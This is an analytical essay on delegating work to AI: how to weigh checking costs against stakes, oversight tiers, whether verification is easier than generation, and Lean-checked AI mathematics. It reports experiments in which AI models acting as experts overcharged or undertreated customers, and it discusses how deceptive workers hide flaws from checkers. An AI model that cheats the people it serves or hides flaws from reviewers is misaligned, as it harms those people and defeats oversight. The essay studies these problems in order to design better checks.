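A professional licence shows that someone passed an examination and completed supervised training, and the regulator can take it away. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent. AI models do well on many professional examinations, but an examination tests only a sample of what a practitioner needs to know. A person's result is still informative, because someone who can answer hard questions about drug doses can nearly always do the easier parts of the job. Amodei himself calls the models' progress somewhat uneven, so a patient can infer less from an AI's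 pass than from a doctor's.

AI models build reputations quickly because so many people use them. Those reputations, like the track records that Tomašev and colleagues rely on, mostly come from work that somebody could judge. Developers also replace their models often, and a new version keeps the old one's name even though it did none of the work that earned the reputation.

AI compares best with human experts when people want second opinions. Few patients consult three doctors, but anyone can ask models from three developers the same question for very little money. The models' opinions may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn about AI checkers. Doctors' opinions can too, since doctors in one town may have trained at the same hospital. A worried user can still take the AI's answer to a person.

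An AI has no career to lose, and although its developer could lose customers, one bad memo among millions hardly affects sales. The employee who passes the memo on risks their own career, so one person still has an incentive to get it right. That risk also gives the employee a reason to hide the AI's part in the work or to blame the AI.

### Experiments with AI as the expert

Fear of punishment may not be the main reason that human experts behave well. Economists have tested this with a laboratory game based on Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's 2006 model of credence goods. A customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 points to her. The expert knows which it is and can give an expensive treatment that solves either problem or a cheap one that solves only the small problem. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6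 points and the cheap one costs 2. If the customer stays out of the market, she gets 1.6 points.

With no rules, a purely selfish expert gives everybody the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices, *p*. The customer should expect this, and her average gain is:

*(½ × 10) − p = 5 − p*

She gains more than 1.6 only if the price, which must be a whole number, is 3 or less. At a price of 3, she gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1. If a liability rule forces the expert to solve her problem, competition should bring the price to 5. She then gains 5 and the expert still gains 1 on average, for a total of 6 points instead of 3.

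In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran this game online with real payments. Human experts were much more honest than the model predicts. Only 15 to 20% chose to overcharge, and about 70% never cheated a customer. The experts were anonymous and met each customer once, so something other than a licence or a reputation was restraining them.

Erlei then replaced the human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and told it to maximise the earnings of the person it represented. With no rules, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Depending on what data the AI had received beforehand, between 44% and 50% of customers approached it, compared with 66% for human experts. The version with no extra data charged 5, so customers who hired it broke even on average and would have earned more by staying out.

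Under the liability rule, the difference in trust disappeared, and about 78% of customers approached the expert whether it was a person or an AI. The total gain was also nearly identical, but customers received a smaller share of it with the AI that had no extra data. The rule guaranteed that the customer's problem would be solved but did not guarantee a fair price, and this AI charged everybody for the expensive treatment. As a result, groups of four customers earned 7.6 points with it, compared with 10.1 with human experts.

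Letting customers see which treatment they received didn't reliably help. Participation in the human market stayed about the same. One version of the AI, which had data from earlier human games, set prices that gave it no reason to favour either treatment, and customers trusted it as much as they trusted people. It still gave every customer the cheap treatment. This matters for proposals to make AI work more transparent, since a user may see every step an AI took without knowing whether those steps were right.

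The harshest result partly reflects Erlei's instruction to maximise earnings. But in simulations where AI models played both sides, the model also tended to cheat when it had no stated objective. When Erlei told it to maximise the total gain for both sides, it became more honest than the human experts in a market without rules. The owner of an AI adviser can therefore set how much it considers the other side's interests.

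In another version, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising everybody's gain and maximising the expert's own. When customers could see the choice, they went to experts who had chosen everybody's gain, and the market did better than one with only people. When the choice was hidden, that improvement disappeared. Customers of a real AI adviser usually can't see its instructions, so the hidden-choice result is probably closer to current practice.

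Erlei and Meub used a newer model, GPT-5.1, for both experts and customers, and let each market run for up to 16 rounds. Most customers entered over time because prices fell, but the experts kept trying to cheat unless the researchers told them to care about the customer. Letting customers remember individual experts made little difference, though each customer knew only their own history and saw no public reviews. The AI customers also focused on low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave the experts. A person who has an AI choose an adviser might therefore get a low price but a bad deal overall.

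These experiments are better evidence about honesty than about competence. The experts in the game always know the right treatment, at no cost, so they can only go wrong on purpose. An AI that gives bad advice on Brazil may be mistaken. A liability rule can't make it know more, but it gives the AI's owner a reason to find a better one.

### One adviser with millions of clients

A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction harms some of her own patients, and other doctors mostly don't share the mistake, but a widely used model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If a million people a week ask it about medicines and the interaction matters to one in 10,000 of them, it misleads 100 people a week, spread across so many towns that no single clinic sees enough cases to notice a pattern. But once somebody notices, the developer can correct the fault for every user at once, which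 is impossible with doctors. So the repetition matters most in work where errors take years to surface.

Advice that would be sound for one company can also fail when several companies follow it. If five appliance makers ask the same model whether to enter the Brazilian market, and it correctly finds room for one more brand, all five may enter and lose money. Five human advisers could also agree, but they would be more likely to differ.

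The volume of AI work creates a further problem. A firm that used to commission one memo on one country can now have fifty memos on fifty countries by the afternoon, and will pursue the market that looks best. If all fifty markets are equally mediocre and each memo is wrong by some random amount, the most attractive memo will be the one with the largest optimistic error. The more unchecked memos the firm compares, the more it should expect the market it chooses to fall short of its memo. Human analysts make errors too, but few firms could ever afford to commission fifty memos from them at once.

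## The case for deciding by what an error would cost

An AI that misfiles a customer's email wastes a few minutes, but one that misjudges the Brazilian market could cost the appliance maker millions of dollars. Supporters of a stakes rule think the size of the possible loss should determine how much a task is checked. They compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents, as factory managers have done for decades.

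### When a check is worth its price

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's result is right, *L* the loss from an undetected error, *q* the share of errors that a check catches, and *c* the cost of the check. On average the check prevents a loss of (1 − p) × q × L, so it pays for itself when:

*(1 − p) × q × L > c*

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and a $100 review catches 80% of its errors. Reviewing 100 tasks would cost $10,000 and catch four of the five errors. The reviews are worth the money only if the average error would cost the firm more than $2,500. Otherwise, it does better to accept the errors.

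The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming published a similar rule for factory parts in 1986. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the same formula, assuming the check catches every defect. Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) calls the logic unimpeachable but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation. The same is true of AI errors. A false citation in a client's report takes a few minutes to correct, but the company may lose the client.

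If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold rises from $2,500 to $5,000, and at 10% it rises to $20,000. A weak check is therefore worth paying for only in high-stakes work, which is odd because it leaves most of the errors in place. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only the output of an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) don't reliably catch its errors. If so, the assumed 80% catch rate may be optimistic.

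Even a good check leaves some risk. With the original numbers, one result in 100 is still wrong after the review. If an error costs $1 million, the average loss is $10,000 per task, and the firm might prefer to give the task to a person. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence work can be so expensive that using a person is cheaper.

These invented figures can be compared with real ones. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenAI, compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 work tasks. The tasks in the wider collection take a professional seven hours on average, and an expert needed over an hour to grade each comparison, so $100 is a plausible price for a check. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. *Management as AI superpower*, in the newsletter One Useful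 Thing, reports 72% for the later GPT-5.2 models and estimates that a worker who spends an hour evaluating each result, and redoes the bad ones, would save about three hours on a seven-hour task.

That estimate depends on the worker being able to tell good results from bad ones in an hour. In the GDPval study, experts agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. A result can also lose a comparison without being wrong. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. If 28% of results were really wrong, though, the $100 review would pay for itself whenever an error cost more than about $450, and a firm would review nearly everything that mattered.

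### Saving attention for the errors that matter

Supporters of a stakes rule also argue that checking everything would overload reviewers and make their reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure.

Suppose a reviewer has one day to check 80 AI results, of which 5% are wrong. An error would cost $20,000 in eight of them and $500 in each of the other 72. If she spends six minutes on every result and catches 20% of the errors, she prevents $1,960 in losses on average. If she instead spends an hour on each of the eight results where an error would cost $20,000, catches 80% of their errors, and leaves the other 72 unread, she prevents $6,400 on average.

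A rule that limits delegation to checkable work doesn't help her decide how to spend the day, because all 80 results may be checkable. It also gives her no reason to treat an unread newsletter differently from an unread contract.

### Work that nobody can check

The harder case for the stakes rule is work with no possible check. Suppose a piece of advice is worth $1,000 if it is right and costs the firm *L* if it is wrong. An AI gives the right advice 90% of the time and costs almost nothing. A human adviser is right 95% of the time and charges $600. The average results are:

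*AI: (0.90 × $1,000) − (0.10 × L) = $900 − 0.10 L*

*Human: (0.95 × $1,000) − (0.05 × L) − $600 = $350 − 0.05 L*

The AI is the better choice when *L* is below $11,000. If the AI is right only 80% of the time, that limit falls to $3,000.

| Loss if the advice is wrong | AI, right 90% of the time | AI, right 80% of the time | Human, right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $800 | $600 | $300 |
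| $5,000 | $400 | −$200 | $100 |
| $10,000 | −$100 | −$1,200 | −$150 |
| $20,000 | −$1,100 | −$3,200 | −$650 |

Where the numbers are negative, the firm would do better to go without advice, which leaves it with $0. *PA-User* (2026), a design for simulating how people treat AI-generated content, has its simulated user accept, verify or discard each item, depending partly on the stakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the firm should use it for losses up to $9,000 and take no advice above that, so the human adviser is never the best option. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the human adviser is the best option for losses between $3,000 and $7,000. The $11,000 threshold applies only to work that somebody has to do, such as a tax return.

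This arithmetic supports people who want to delegate uncheckable work, because it shows that the AI is the better choice when the possible loss is small enough. It also gives their opponents grounds for a limit, since the risk of a sufficiently expensive error outweighs the $600 saving.

### The accuracy that nobody knows

Small changes in the AI's accuracy move the threshold a long way. It is $3,000 at 80% accuracy, $11,000 at 90% and $59,000 at 94%. A firm that can't judge the advice can't easily find out which of these figures applies. This is the main objection to the stakes rule, and a serious one, because the rule depends most on *p* in the work where *p* is hardest to know.

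Factories have this problem to a lesser degree. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, Deming's rule assumes that a product containing a defective part will fail its final test, so a factory that inspects no parts still learns how many were bad. A memo with the wrong market size doesn't fail any test, so the firm may not learn how often its AI is wrong or what the errors cost.

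Asking the AI how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 matches of a question-answering game in which expert players could choose when to rely on AI teammates. When the players and the AI disagreed, the models' reported confidence was hardly a better guide than chance. Quiz questions have known answers, and there is no obvious reason for confidence to be a better guide on strategy.

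One reply is to use a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the firm thinks the AI's accuracy is somewhere between 80% and 90%. If an error would cost less than $3,000, the firm should use the AI at either accuracy, and if it would cost more than $11,000, the firm should hire the adviser at either accuracy. The uncertainty matters only between those amounts. When an error would cost $5,000, using an AI that turns out to be right 80% of the time costs an average of $300 more per task than hiring the adviser. Hiring the adviser when the AI would have been right 90% of the time also costs an extra $300. When an error would cost $10,000, the first mistake costs $1,050 and the second costs $50. So a firm that doesn't know the AI's accuracy has more reason to be cautious as the stakes rise.

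The firm can also use the formula to work out how accurate the AI would have to be. If an error costs $20,000, skipping a $100 review that catches 80% of errors makes sense only if the AI is right more than 99.4% of the time. The firm can doubt that an AI's contract summary is that reliable without a precise estimate of *p*. For advice that nobody can check, the AI's accuracy has to be close enough to the human's. If an error costs $59,000, the AI can be at most one percentage point less accurate, and few firms could defend a claim that precise.

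A pessimistic estimate is still a guess, which weakens this reply. If the firm has no evidence, 80% is no better founded than 50%. The human adviser's 95% may also be a guess, and a firm that is pessimistic only about the AI will choose the person for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

Another reply is to wait until the correct answers are known and record how often the results were right. Baudin's post estimates the chance that the next result will be right using a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which divides the number of successes plus one by the number of trials plus two. The estimate is 50% with no record and 90% after eight results that are all right.

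This works well for a firm that forecasts the sales of 40 products every quarter, because it gets 160 outcomes a year. A firm that enters one new country a year would need eight years of perfect advice to reach 90%, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The record would also leave out any country the AI wrongly advised against.

Some supporters would have a firm audit a random sample of the AI's work, which helps when a check exists but costs too much to use every time. A firm that commissions 100 literature reviews could have a librarian repeat the search for five of them. If each repeat costs $1,000, the audit adds $50 per review and shows roughly how often the AI misses an important paper.

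As with the million PDF files, though, an audit does little about errors in the work it skips. In Baudin's example, a supplier has delivered a million parts with three defects. Inspecting 510 parts from the next batch of 1,000 only raises the chance that the batch has no defects from 99.6% to 99.8%. A contractor who expects few checks may also stop following the contract, according to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an economic model of contractors who use language models.

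Auditing can't help with the choice of a research direction, because paying more for the check doesn't make the answer available sooner. For that kind of work, the firm can only rely on its pessimistic guess.

### Errors that somebody can undo

*L* is the harm done before somebody notices the error plus the cost of fixing it, so it depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse the error. A bad sentence in a draft email does almost no harm, but the same sentence in a sent email may lose the firm a customer. A firm can therefore often check reversible work once it is in use, when problems are easier to see.

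Irreversible actions have to be checked before the AI takes them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing them afterwards isn't enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. To limit the delay, it suggests holding only the irreversible step for approval while the AI continues with any work that doesn't depend on it.

Firms can sometimes check advice that nobody could check on paper by making the decision more reversible. Suppose a failed office in Brazil would cost the appliance maker $2 million. It could first spend $50,000 on selling a small shipment through a local distributor, and suppose this would reveal a bad market three times out of four. The trial is then a check with *q* = 0.75 and *c* = $50,000, and it is worth running unless the AI's recommendation is right more than 96.7% of the time. Since nobody would claim that for a market-entry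 memo, the firm can decide on the trial without knowing *p*. The trial has other drawbacks, such as warning rivals and losing a season of sales, but they would have to be large to change the decision.

Expected loss is a poor guide when an error could ruin a firm. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but a firm with $5 million can survive only the second. Expected loss is also a poor guide for errors that kill patients, because later successes can't make up for a death. A rule based on stakes should therefore require more checking for such errors than expected loss alone would justify.

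### Small errors across many tasks

A firm that looks at one task at a time can accept a large total loss without noticing. Suppose an AI answers 100,000 routine customer questions a year, gets 5% of them wrong, and each wrong answer costs $20. A $5 review that catches 80% of errors saves money only when an error costs more than $125, so the firm skips it and loses $100,000 a year to errors.

That total is a better reason to look for the causes of errors than to check every answer, because checking them all would cost $500,000 and save $80,000. Reviewing 1,000 answers would cost $5,000 and turn up about 40 errors. If half of them came from one badly worded instruction, rewriting it would save around $50,000 a year.

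When many errors have the same cause, the loss can grow faster than the number of errors. If the AI misreads the warranty and refuses one valid claim, the firm can apologise and pay. If it refuses 5,000 valid claims for the same reason, the firm may face a lawsuit or a regulator, and the loss is much more than 5,000 times as large. The firm should therefore estimate *L* for all the answers that could fail together. Faults that affect many answers are easy to find. A reviewer who reads ten answers at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 30% of answers. If the fault affects 1% of answers, the reviewer has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance.

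Errors can also accumulate within a single piece of work. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, the strongest models corrupted about a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. If the damage came at a steady rate, each edit corrupted about 1.4% of the content that was still correct. Few people would think a review worthwhile to prevent so little damage, but after 50 edits at that rate about half the document would be wrong. The stakes of an edit therefore depend on how much harm errors in the whole document could do.

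### Sorting the four tasks into tiers

A firm would turn this reasoning into a few tiers, because employees won't estimate four quantities for every task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy for AI agents, adapted from those for self-driving cars. It adds separate ratings for factors such as reversibility, the effect on customers and markets, and how many parties an agent affects. One tier requires a human to approve every material action, and an agent earns it only if the log shows that those approvals are substantive.

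A simpler set of tiers, based on the loss from an error, would sort the four running examples like this:

| Loss from an error | Checking before use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | None, apart from occasional audits | A literature review for background reading |
| Moderate, or large but mostly easy to undo | The cheapest check that catches most errors | The port of Bun; a memo that narrows 20 countries down to five |
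| Large and hard to undo, but a reliable check exists | A full check by a named person | A literature review behind a clinical guideline |
| Large and hard to undo, with no reliable check | A person decides, using the AI's work as one source, or the firm commits in stages | A memo on opening an office in Brazil; a research direction for the next few years |

A task's tier depends on how its result will be used. The port of Bun is in the second row because its developers could fix regressions after release. If the program controlled a pacemaker, the same port would belong in the third row, and a million passing tests might not be enough.

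The last row of the table comes close to a checkable-only rule, since the firm doesn't rely on the AI's judgment alone for a large commitment. The stakes rule differs from a checkable-only rule mainly in the first row, where it permits work that nobody checks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and also relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. Relaxing them suits software with good tests but not the work in the last row, because nobody can judge that work.

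### Why employees check less than their employer would want

Tiers help only if the person doing the work applies them, and that person usually has less to lose from an error than the firm does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A worker chooses how likely she is to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She wants the work to be right but also to save effort. The employer gains more than she does from a right result, loses more from a wrong one, and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

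In their main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a right result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The AI costs nothing to use, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 points of effort. Her average results are:

*By hand: (0.75 × 8) − (0.25 × 6) − 2 = 2.5*

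*AI without checking: (0.65 × 8) − (0.35 × 6) = 3.1*

If the worker can't spot the AI's errors, she will delegate the task and accept whatever the AI returns. The employer gets 6.9 points when she works by hand and 4.9 when she delegates, so the choice that is best for her leaves the employer 2 points worse off. She delegates because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the extra accuracy, not because she is careless or has misjudged the AI.

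The result changes if she is good at checking. The table shows her best use of AI at three skill levels, calculated from the same numbers.

| How she does the task | Chance of a right result | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI, no check, because she can't spot errors | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, light check that catches 8% of errors | 67% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
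| AI, careful check that catches 42% of errors | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |

All three workers prefer to use AI, but only the strongest checker is worth more to the employer with it than without it. The light checker's checks might reassure a manager, but the employer is still worse off when that worker uses AI.

The model also produces abrupt switches between working by hand, delegating with a check and delegating without one. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. If a worker can't spot errors and working by hand takes 1.3 points of effort, she does everything herself and the employer gets 7.1 points. At 1.5 points of effort, she delegates everything and the employer gets 4.9. An employer could therefore see good work for months and then a sudden drop after a small change in workload.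 Huang and colleagues also tested a deduction from the worker's payoff that grows with the amount she delegates. This smoothed the switch but didn't remove the harm.

A better AI can leave the employer worse off for the same reason. Suppose working by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 1 point and she can't spot errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she works by hand and the employer gets 7.2 points. If it improves to 70%, she switches to it and the employer gets 6.2. If she switches because she wrongly believes it has improved, the employer gets 4.9. So not knowing *p* does harm even without a written stakes rule.

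These results come from a theoretical model of one worker doing one task, with a fixed ability to check and no learning. Huang and colleagues applied it to real data only as an illustration, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays and assumed values for the employer's gains and losses. The clinician was right about all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Under the model, this clinician should work without the AI. One clinician's results can't show how common such cases are, but the mechanism requires only that the employee bear less of the loss than the employer, which is true of most jobs.

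An employer could try to correct this by giving the worker a larger share of the gains. But the worker who can't spot errors and spends 2 points of effort by hand would go back to working by hand only if her reward for a right result rose from 8 points to more than 14. The employer would pay out at least 4.5 points on average to recover 2.

Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where the employer can observe it, leads more of them to check and reduces the harm. But this pays for effort, and a worker who can't recognise errors may spend more time checking and still find nothing. In their examples, it is usually cheaper to improve a worker's ability to check than her speed at doing the task by hand.

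## Whether checking is easier than doing the work

The checkable-only rule gives up little if most work is easier to check than to do. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued about this since 2022. Christiano thinks checking is usually much easier. He argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that people can tell a program is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth thinks this holds only for some kinds of work, and that people generalize from the cases where checking is easy.

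### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Much of the idea's appeal comes from computer science. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, because someone who tries dividing by each prime in turn succeeds only on the 23rd, 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

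NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For example, whether a number has a factor between 2 and a given limit is an NP question, because a computer can check a proposed factor by division. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions lie outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some answers are much easier to check than to find.

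The definition covers only "yes" answers. Someone can prove that a solution exists by producing it, but to prove that none exists, they have to show that they looked everywhere. For the same reason, it is hard to check a literature review for omissions.

Wentworth objects that NP includes only problems whose answers are quick to check. So for problems that are easy to check, the theory supports the claim that checking is easier than doing, but it isn't very informative about other problems.

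### Wentworth's counterexample

Checking a result can be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one easy program, the "hello" program that obviously halts, against every possible program. A fairer example is a worker who multiplies two huge primes, hands over only the product, and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. Producing the claim takes a moment, but checking it means factoring the number. If the worker also hands over the two primes, the check is quick. Whether a result can be checked therefore depends partly on what evidence the worker has to supply with it.

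Christiano similarly replies that the checker only has to recognise clear successes. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the worker can build a twelve-inch pile, and anyone can see that it is tall enough. If the worker builds one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. In the same way, a customer who receives a program that nobody can follow can ask for one that obviously halts.

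Rejecting any work that isn't clearly good is a sensible way to apply a checkable-only rule, but it works only where clear successes are possible. A customer can demand simpler code, but a laboratory can't reject every doubtful research direction and wait for an obviously right one, because there are none.

Wentworth answers that the strategy is weak against a worker who is trying to deceive the checker, because such a worker would look for results that seem clear but aren't. The checker has to look everywhere, because the worker needs only one good place to hide a flaw. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

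Christiano replies that under such a penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. If a check finds a planted flaw one time in five, a contractor who plants a flaw in each of ten jobs has an 89% chance of getting caught at least once, which would deter most contractors. However, four out of five flaws get through, so a low catch rate is much less reassuring when a single flaw could ruin the firm.

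His other reply is that the checker can have help. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but once somebody points one out, others can confirm it by carrying out the attack. AI systems could therefore search for holes and leave people to confirm them. Christiano asked for examples of flaws that remain hard to recognise even after they are pointed out. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was.

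Wentworth thinks the lack of examples proves little, because people wouldn't notice such flaws if they were common. He also mentions juries, which often seem to reach the wrong verdict even after lawyers on both sides have pointed out the problems. Another participant noted that confirming each reported flaw doesn't show that none are left. This is probably the most serious difficulty with Christiano's reply. A firm about to release a program wants to know that the program has no serious holes, and a list of holes already fixed doesn't show that.

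### Checking cheaply and checking well

John Wentworth later extended the argument to ordinary purchases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He estimates that most of the things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. A badly placed screen, for example, can give its owner a sore neck for a long time before anyone works out why. Since buyers don't see such faults, manufacturers gain little by fixing them. He expects AI's work to have similar unnoticed faults, because people who delegate often don't know what to look for in the result.

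Several researchers closer to Christiano's view replied that Wentworth was attacking a claim nobody had made. They hold only that checking is easier than doing the work, not that it is easy. A shopper who misses a fridge's faults still couldn't build a better one, and anybody can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make bottles. Christiano didn't join that discussion, but one participant who knows his views said the essay misdescribed them.

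Both sides can be right, because Christiano's side mostly addresses whether checks are easy, while Wentworth's examples are about checks that miss problems. Work is checkable only if a check is both easy and reliable, and Christiano's side has a strong case only for the first. Filling a bottle with water is an easy and reliable test for leaks, but it doesn't show whether the plastic is safe. Restricting delegation to checkable work would therefore exclude a good deal of work that is easier to check than to do, and so lose more of the benefits of delegation than Christiano's claim suggests.

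Nobody has measured how much more. Wentworth accepts that his view is testable, but a test would require detailed investigations of many different products. He still puts the chance that Christiano is basically right at about zero, which seems hard to justify from a handful of examples.

How easily work can be checked also depends on its size. One programmer in the discussion said that if a colleague took over the next step of his work, he would be lost and would rather have done it himself, but that he could review a complete feature much faster than he could build it. He found it hard to judge whether the company needed the feature, because that depended on the whole plan. If his experience is typical, splitting a task too finely can make it harder to check, which complicates the contract-first decomposition that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

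### Preparing the check in advance

People can make more work checkable by preparing the check before the work starts. Bun's test suite made its port to Rust checkable, and an answer key does the same for work with known answers. The appliance maker could have its staff write correct replies to 200 typical customer questions, then compare each new AI model's replies with theirs before using the model.

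Preparing a check saves time only if the firm uses it often enough. A test that takes 40 hours to write and saves five hours of reviewing each time breaks even after eight uses, and a check for a memo on entering Brazil would never be used that often. Preparing a check can also take as much work as the job itself. Wentworth says that describing precisely what a program should do, in a language that verification tools can read, takes at least as much work as writing the program. A test also covers only what its writers thought of.

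For some problems, the worker can supply a certificate, which is extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions certificates for prime numbers and for some kinds of optimisation, where the certificate shows that no better answer exists.

Suppose the appliance maker earns $30 on a blender and $20 on a toaster. A blender takes two hours of assembly and one of packing, and a toaster takes one hour of each. The factory has 100 hours of assembly and 80 of packing. An AI recommends 20 blenders and 60 toasters, for a profit of $1,800. The manager can easily check that the plan fits the hours available, but she also wants to know whether another plan would earn more. The AI's certificate is to value every hour of either kind at $10:

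*Blender: (2 × $10) + (1 × $10) = $30 of hours, for $30 of profit*

*Toaster: (1 × $10) + (1 × $10) = $20 of hours, for $20 of profit*

*All available hours: (100 × $10) + (80 × $10) = $1,800*

No product earns more than the value of the hours it uses, so no plan can earn more than $1,800. The manager can confirm this in a minute without comparing any other plans. However, the certificate doesn't show whether the factory can sell 60 toasters, because it takes the profit figures as given.

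### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its assumptions, and no referee has to look for a gap in the reasoning.

Easier checking would make a big difference to AI mathematics, because research-level proofs are hard to check by hand. OpenAI published its attempts at ten expert-written problems in February 2026 and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review." By August, Lean was doing some of the checking. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts for the solutions and partial solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and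 theoretical computer science* with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for nearly 90 years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's figures: the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. On those figures, checking took about a fifth as long as doing the work, as Christiano would expect.

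But Lean checks only what somebody has written in Lean. If a careless formal statement accidentally covers no cases, Lean will accept a meaningless proof of it. The Lean version can also differ from the paper that people read. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a difference in the Navier–Stokes work, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a real solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result probably stands, but a mathematician who studies the paper would be relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

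### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. If a specialist needed only a week to referee each manuscript, refereeing them all would take one person about 15 years.

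About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors and called the manuscripts raw research data. In August it had released ten results and formalised the arguments, but when it released hundreds, it published more than half without that check.

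On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. A Lean proof that matched the papers would have exposed a mistake like that. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, though some of the changes only clarified a statement or corrected a citation. The company told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

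The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only what the company had found and announced in the first days, so it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean check. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many results independent mathematicians have confirmed. The release's claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results usually need months or years of expert review, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted on the release did not endorse the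 findings.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. This would help outsiders judge how far to trust the model. The 372 groups are the results OpenAI considered worth publishing, so comparing them with the 4,000 problems doesn't give a success rate.

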